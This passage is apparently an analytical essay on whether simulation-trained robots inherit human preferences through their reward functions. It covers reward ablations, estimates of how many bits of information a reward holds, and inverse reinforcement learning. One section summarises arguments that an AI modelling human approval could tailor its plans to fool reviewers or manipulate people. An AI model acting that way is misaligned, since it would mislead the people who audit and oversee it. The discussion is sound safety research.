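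Two raters from the same team are a very small panel, though few people would dispute their verdict on a robot that hops backwards. The raters agreed less about naturalness in general (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had done the task (0.83). An image-based judge also can't see how hard a robot is pressing. The researchers expect stronger reward-writing systems to widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless somebody adds naturalness to the objective or the feedback.

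## Whether agents trained without human data still carry human preferences

Even when a language model writes the reward, a person has usually decided what counts as success. This makes it doubtful that a robot trained in simulation owes nothing to human preferences. The case against that idea is short:

1. Designers could have written other rewards for the same robot and task.
2. Their choices reflect what they prefer.
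3. Training passes those choices on to the agent's behaviour.
4. The agent therefore carries human preferences.

Together, the premises mean that rewards encode preferences and transmit them to the agent. They don't have to hold for every reward term. If a robot takes long steps because somebody liked long steps, it carries a human preference, though perhaps only in a weak sense of "carries".

### How much choice physics leaves

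Physics is the obvious reason to doubt that designers had much choice. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) replaced most of the usual reward terms with explicit limits, including limits on joint speed and torque. Engineers can set some of these limits automatically from the file that describes the robot to the simulator, so those numbers are hardly a matter of taste. Three reward terms remained, and the team tuned only one weight while training controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot.

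But the file doesn't specify a gait. Kim and colleagues mention a trotting pattern as a limit that suits four-legged robots of any size, though an engineer still has to decide that the robot should trot.

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) sorts rewards and limits by whether they define the task, make the motion safe and transferable, or impose a style. The torque limit comes from the hardware, because the small four-legged robot, Solo-12, should not apply more than 3 newton metres at a joint. The style limits, by contrast, require that on flat ground the body tilts by no more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and at most two feet touch the ground while the robot is moving. A four-legged robot can walk without obeying the two-foot rule, since the energy-saving A1 described earlier walked slowly by putting its feet down one at a time, which usually leaves three on the ground.

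Physics restricts where these style preferences can apply. A robot can't keep its body level while climbing onto a platform as high as itself. When the style limits were enforced everywhere, the real robot got over stairs, a slope and a high platform in 34 percent of attempts. When the limits applied only on flat ground, it succeeded in 79 percent.

According to the survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), there are no general rules for choosing the components of a reward. Physics rules out many rewards, but it seems to leave designers many choices, especially when the terrain is easy.

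### Rewarding things that nobody wants

Some rewards only make learning easier, so a designer's choice of reward doesn't always reflect what the designer prefers. The online post *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?* gives the example of a trainer who teaches a dog to stand on its hind legs by rewarding it when its front paws are slightly off the ground.

Robot designers do this too. Seo and colleagues start training with weak penalties and strengthen them as the simulated robots stay upright for longer, because this makes exploration easier. The half-strength penalties used partway through training presumably don't reflect a posture that anyone prefers.

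A trainer who gives a dog treats for half-raising its paws may want it to stand up, so the treats as a whole reflect a preference even if no single treat does. The case for a human preference is weaker when a temporary training aid leaves a permanent habit. If the dog keeps half-raising its paws at dinner time, that habit comes from the training method, and nobody wanted it. Some of a reward's effects on a robot are probably similar, and it would be wrong to count them as human preferences.

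### Terms that never make a difference

A preference can also be written into the reward without affecting what the robot learns. In *CaT*, breaking a limit scales down all of the robot's future reward. If the maximum reduction is 25 percent, a violation half as bad as the worst recent ones reduces that reward by 12.5 percent. If the robot never comes near the limit, its reward isn't reduced, so the limit can't affect its training.

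A trained robot may obey a limit because the limit was part of its training. Only an ablation that removes the limit from training can show whether this is the reason.

In *Acrobotics*, Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) ablated the reward terms for a simulated ANYmal that crosses an obstacle course. They trained four policies with the full reward to estimate the normal range of results, then removed one term at a time.

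| Term removed | Robots that finished the course | Average sum of squared torques |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 to 100% | 14,526 to 15,990 |
| Penalty on changes in torque | 89% | 14,996 |
| Penalty on joint acceleration | 92% | 16,677 |
| Reward for trotting | 66% | 14,300 |
| Penalty on abrupt commands | 0.2% | 16,136 |
| Penalty on torque | 1.2% | 31,588 |

The penalty on changes in torque had a weight a million times smaller than the penalty on abrupt commands, and removing it made no clear difference. If a designer added it because they liked smooth motion, that preference had no clear effect on the robot.

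The reward terms with the largest effects aren't good evidence that the designers passed their preferences on to the robot either. Without the penalties on torque or abrupt commands, the robot could hardly finish the course, so any competent designer would probably want something like them. Even the reward for trotting, which applied only on flat ground and looks like a matter of style, seems to have helped the robot learn the task.

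Still, the argument holds even if only some preferences reach the agent. When Sony's researchers removed parts of the collision penalties from their racing agent's reward, it drove much more aggressively but could still race. That is a better test than one in which the robot stops working, because removing a preference about how to do a task should change how the agent behaves without preventing it from doing the task.

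### Behaviour without representation

Even if a robot walks the way its designer likes, it may not internally represent the designer or the designer's taste. Similarly, a worn shoe carries information about how its owner walks without containing a model of the owner.

Turner (2022) explains in *Reward is not the optimization target* that, under algorithms such as proximal policy optimization, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. It need not give the agent a goal of getting reward, or any concept of reward.

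Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner argues that this favours whatever goes along with reward just as strongly as it favours aiming for reward. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours agents that reach red objects as much as agents that seek reward.

The point is easy to accept for a walking robot, because its policy usually doesn't observe the reward and runs without the reward function after training. The critic, which predicts the return, usually isn't deployed on the robot either. Andrychowicz and colleagues used Dactyl's critic only during training, and gave it the hand's joint angles and speeds, which the policy did not receive.

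A policy may still contain something similar to a critic after the critic is thrown away. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) studied large robot policies that combine vision, language and action. It used probes, small models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity, and found signals related to how well the task was going. In one test with OpenVLA, a probe accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in how well the task was going. OpenVLA learned from demonstrations, so the result may not apply to a small walking policy. An estimate of whether a task is going well is also much less than a representation of what somebody likes.

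Probes could help settle the question for other agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used them on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The researchers tested whether the agent's network represented the squares it would later step onto and the directions in which it would push boxes, and they could read whole plans from its internal activity. A designer's taste would be harder to test for, because a probe learns from cases in which the thing it detects varies. In an ordinary walking reward, the weights that express the designer's taste stay the same or follow one fixed schedule, so a probe would have no variation to learn from.

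Some policies, however, receive the weights as an input. *AMOR* (2025) trains one policy for many combinations of weights, so that people can adjust the weights after training. *PCHC* (2026) gives a humanoid a list of numbers that sets the importance of each objective, and draws new lists at random during training. These policies must represent the trade-off in some form, since they respond to it. But they receive only numbers, with no information about who chose them or why.

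### Why it matters whether AI systems model people

Human preferences in a reward function matter more for AI safety than for how a robot walks. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that researchers should put more effort into advanced AI that works without models of people, such as models that predict what people will approve of.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that AI systems that don't model people are easier to audit. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system for people to review. If the AI models transit but not people, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, the plan may look good because the AI has fitted it to the reviewers' judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests, which makes the student's score a weaker measure of how well they know the subject.

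Another reason is the risk of bugs. If a programmer gets a sign wrong, the system pursues the opposite of its goal. That would be bad in a system that solves puzzles, but much worse in one whose goal refers directly to what people value. A system that understands people well could also use that knowledge to manipulate them. If it cares about human values, outsiders could threaten those values to influence it.

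Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a generated virtual world, as simulation-trained robots are, is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. But they concede that even tasks that seem independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". A collection of puzzles, for example, contains information about whoever designed it.

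They also concede that some of the audit problem remains even without human models. If reviewers keep rejecting flawed designs and debugging the system, the process as a whole drifts towards designs that satisfy the reviewers. They worry less about this outer loop than about a system that optimises for approval while it runs.

Robot designers run this kind of loop when they train, watch and adjust the reward. If they stop when the walk looks right, its appearance is weak evidence that it is sound. A temperature sensor on the hip motors or a force plate under the feet would provide a more independent check, unless the designers had already tuned the reward to improve those readings.

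Rohin Shah, who led the work on preferences implicit in the state of the world, disagrees that avoiding human models is a promising plan. Shah argues that an AI system could do a huge number of things, and each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities. The most useful systems will be those that get the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system that knows in detail what people want understands people well, so it has all the problems Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid. A system that gets few bits is safer in this respect but less useful.

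This seems right for an assistant that has to organise somebody's life, but a robot that walks where an operator sends it can be useful with very little information about people. Shah also thinks how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, though feedback on how it reaches a result gives it more information about humans than feedback on the result alone. Penalties on posture and gait are feedback on how a robot reaches a result, so hand-written rewards that include them contain some extra information about humans.

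### Estimating the number of bits

Suppose a reward has ten terms and the designer picks each weight from six powers of ten. There are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sets of weights, and

log₂(6¹⁰) = 10 × 2.585 ≈ 26 bits

This figure is a maximum, reached only if every set of weights is equally likely. Some sets are duplicates, because multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change the best policy, but leaving these out lowers the figure only to 25.6.

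Much of this information is about the robot and the software's units, as with the tiny weights on squared torque. If the mechanics and the units narrow each weight to two of the six values, the designer's choice between them adds one bit per weight. Preferences then account for 10 bits, and the robot and the software account for the other 16.

Real reward functions can be larger. The reward table of *ECHO* (2026), a system that turns language into humanoid movement, has 17 weights between 0.00000002 and 5. If each weight could have any first digit and any of nine powers of ten, the table would hold up to 108 bits of information. But 11 of the 17 weights are 0.5 or 1, so the real figure is probably much lower.

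A designer also chooses which terms to include and what posture to prefer. These choices can hold about as much information as the weights. The table compares them with 4.5 seconds of motion capture, the length of the dog movement that trained the A1.

| Source | Assumptions | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weights | Six possible values each | 26 |
| Choice of ten terms | From a list of 30 | 25 |
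| Default pose | Three leg angles, 40 possible values each | 16 |
| Motion clips, raw | 12 joints, 50 frames a second, 8 bits per angle | 21,600 |
| Motion clips, simplified | 12 joints, 10 frames a second, 6 bits per angle | 3,240 |
| One half-second gait cycle, repeated | Same as the simplified clips | 360 |

The simplified figures assume that the joints make no important movements faster than five cycles a second. The last row shows that a steady gait contains little information, however long the recording, because each cycle repeats the one before. Even so, 360 bits is several times the 67 bits in the first three rows. Tolerances, terrain and rules for ending attempts would add to the hand-written total. Seo and colleagues, for instance, set the target speeds to zero a fifth of the time so that the robot learns to stand still.

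Motion clips can also supply information that the reward weights used to supply. *OmniRetarget* (2025) trains a humanoid on clean reference movements with only five reward terms, while earlier systems used many extra terms to make up for errors in their references. By the first estimate, five weights hold at most 13 bits, so nearly all the information about how to move comes from the references.

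Human ratings can supply more information than tuning by hand. If a designer trains 50 versions of a robot and keeps the favourite, that choice provides at most log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 bits. The 4,000 video comparisons described earlier, which were used to make robot hands look more human, could provide several thousand bits. This fits Kumar and Garrabrant's view that the outer loop is the weaker influence.

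### A taste in gaits is not a theory of people

The number of bits doesn't measure how dangerous the information is. The wrong sign that Kumar and Garrabrant describe is a single bit and could ruin a system whose goal refers to human values, while thousands of bits about how a dog moves its legs don't help an agent deceive anyone.

To deceive someone, a system has to predict what that person will notice, believe and do. A preference for long steps or parallel feet doesn't provide that ability. Neither does a motion-capture clip, which contains far more human detail than a list of reward weights, but only about how limbs move. If a smoothness penalty had the wrong sign, the robot would shake, and an engineer would see it at once.

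Agents that deal with people or opponents are a harder case. A racing agent has to anticipate what nearby drivers will do, whatever its reward contains. It can learn to do this from other drivers in the simulator, including copies of itself, and some of what it learns may also apply to human drivers. This ability seems to depend more on the task and the training opponents than on the designer's reward weights.

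### A designer who is not human

A non-human designer might be blind and sense the world through vibrations in the ground. If it trained the same Unitree G1 to walk at the same commanded speeds, it would probably penalise falls and overheated motors, as people do. It might also penalise hard footsteps heavily, because it would find them unpleasant, and leave out any term for how the arms swing.

Comparing the two trained robots would show how much the designers' preferences matter. If both walked the same way, physics and the task would be the likely explanation. If the human-designed robot swung its arms and the other shuffled softly, each gait would partly reflect its designer's preferences. But shared features might not all come from physics, since both designers might prefer robots that don't break.

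A language model that writes rewards is a rough substitute for this experiment, which nobody can run. Ma and colleagues measured how closely rewards written by their language-model system, Eureka, correlated with those written by experts for nine robot tasks. Most of the correlations were weak and a few were negative, with lower correlations on harder tasks. Many of the rewards that differed from the experts' still trained better robots than the experts' rewards did, by the tasks' own measures. This is good evidence that designers have a lot of freedom in how they write rewards, though two weakly correlated rewards can still lead to similar behaviour.

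A language model learned from human writing, so it is not a true outsider. Ma and colleagues point out that the tasks became public around or after GPT-4's training cut-off, so GPT-4 probably hadn't seen much about them, but it could have seen many similar rewards. People also supplied the measure of success, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that Eureka can't define this measure for itself.

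In another of Ma and colleagues' experiments, starting Eureka from an expert's reward worked better than using either Eureka or the expert's reward alone. The researchers suspect that designers are good at knowing which quantities matter but less good at combining them. If so, the choice of terms in a reward may be a better record of what people want than the weights.

### An observer who sees only the robot

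An observer given only the trained policy, with no reward function or notes, would struggle to work out what its designer liked. Skalse and colleagues found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes exactly what remains unknown for an agent that usually picks better actions but keeps some randomness. With the amount of randomness set to 1, every reward that fits the policy has the form

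reward = log(probability of the action) + v(current state) − γ × average v(next state)

where v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Suppose the robot takes a long step 80 percent of the time and a short one 20 percent. The difference between the logarithms is 1.39, so a long step must be worth 1.39 more than a short one once everything that follows is included. But the observer can't tell whether the designer rewarded long steps directly or rewarded the positions they lead to.

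If the observer had a second policy trained on the same reward, but with a different discount factor or on a sufficiently different robot, they could work out the reward up to a constant. This assumes that training finds the best policy each time, which it often doesn't.

With one robot, the observer could still compare it with other G1 robots and notice that it keeps its feet unusually parallel. They might guess that somebody wanted this, but they couldn't tell whether the reason was taste, concern that the robot would trip, or a line of code copied from another project.

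No observer could learn more about the designer than the reward and the rest of the set-up contained, because training can't add such information. Picking one designer out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, which is all the information about preferences that the weights contained in the estimate above. The observer would therefore need every weight to leave a visible trace in the gait, and the obstacle-course ablations suggest that some leave none. The observer would probably learn more about the robot's makers from its body, which has two arms, two legs and roughly human proportions.
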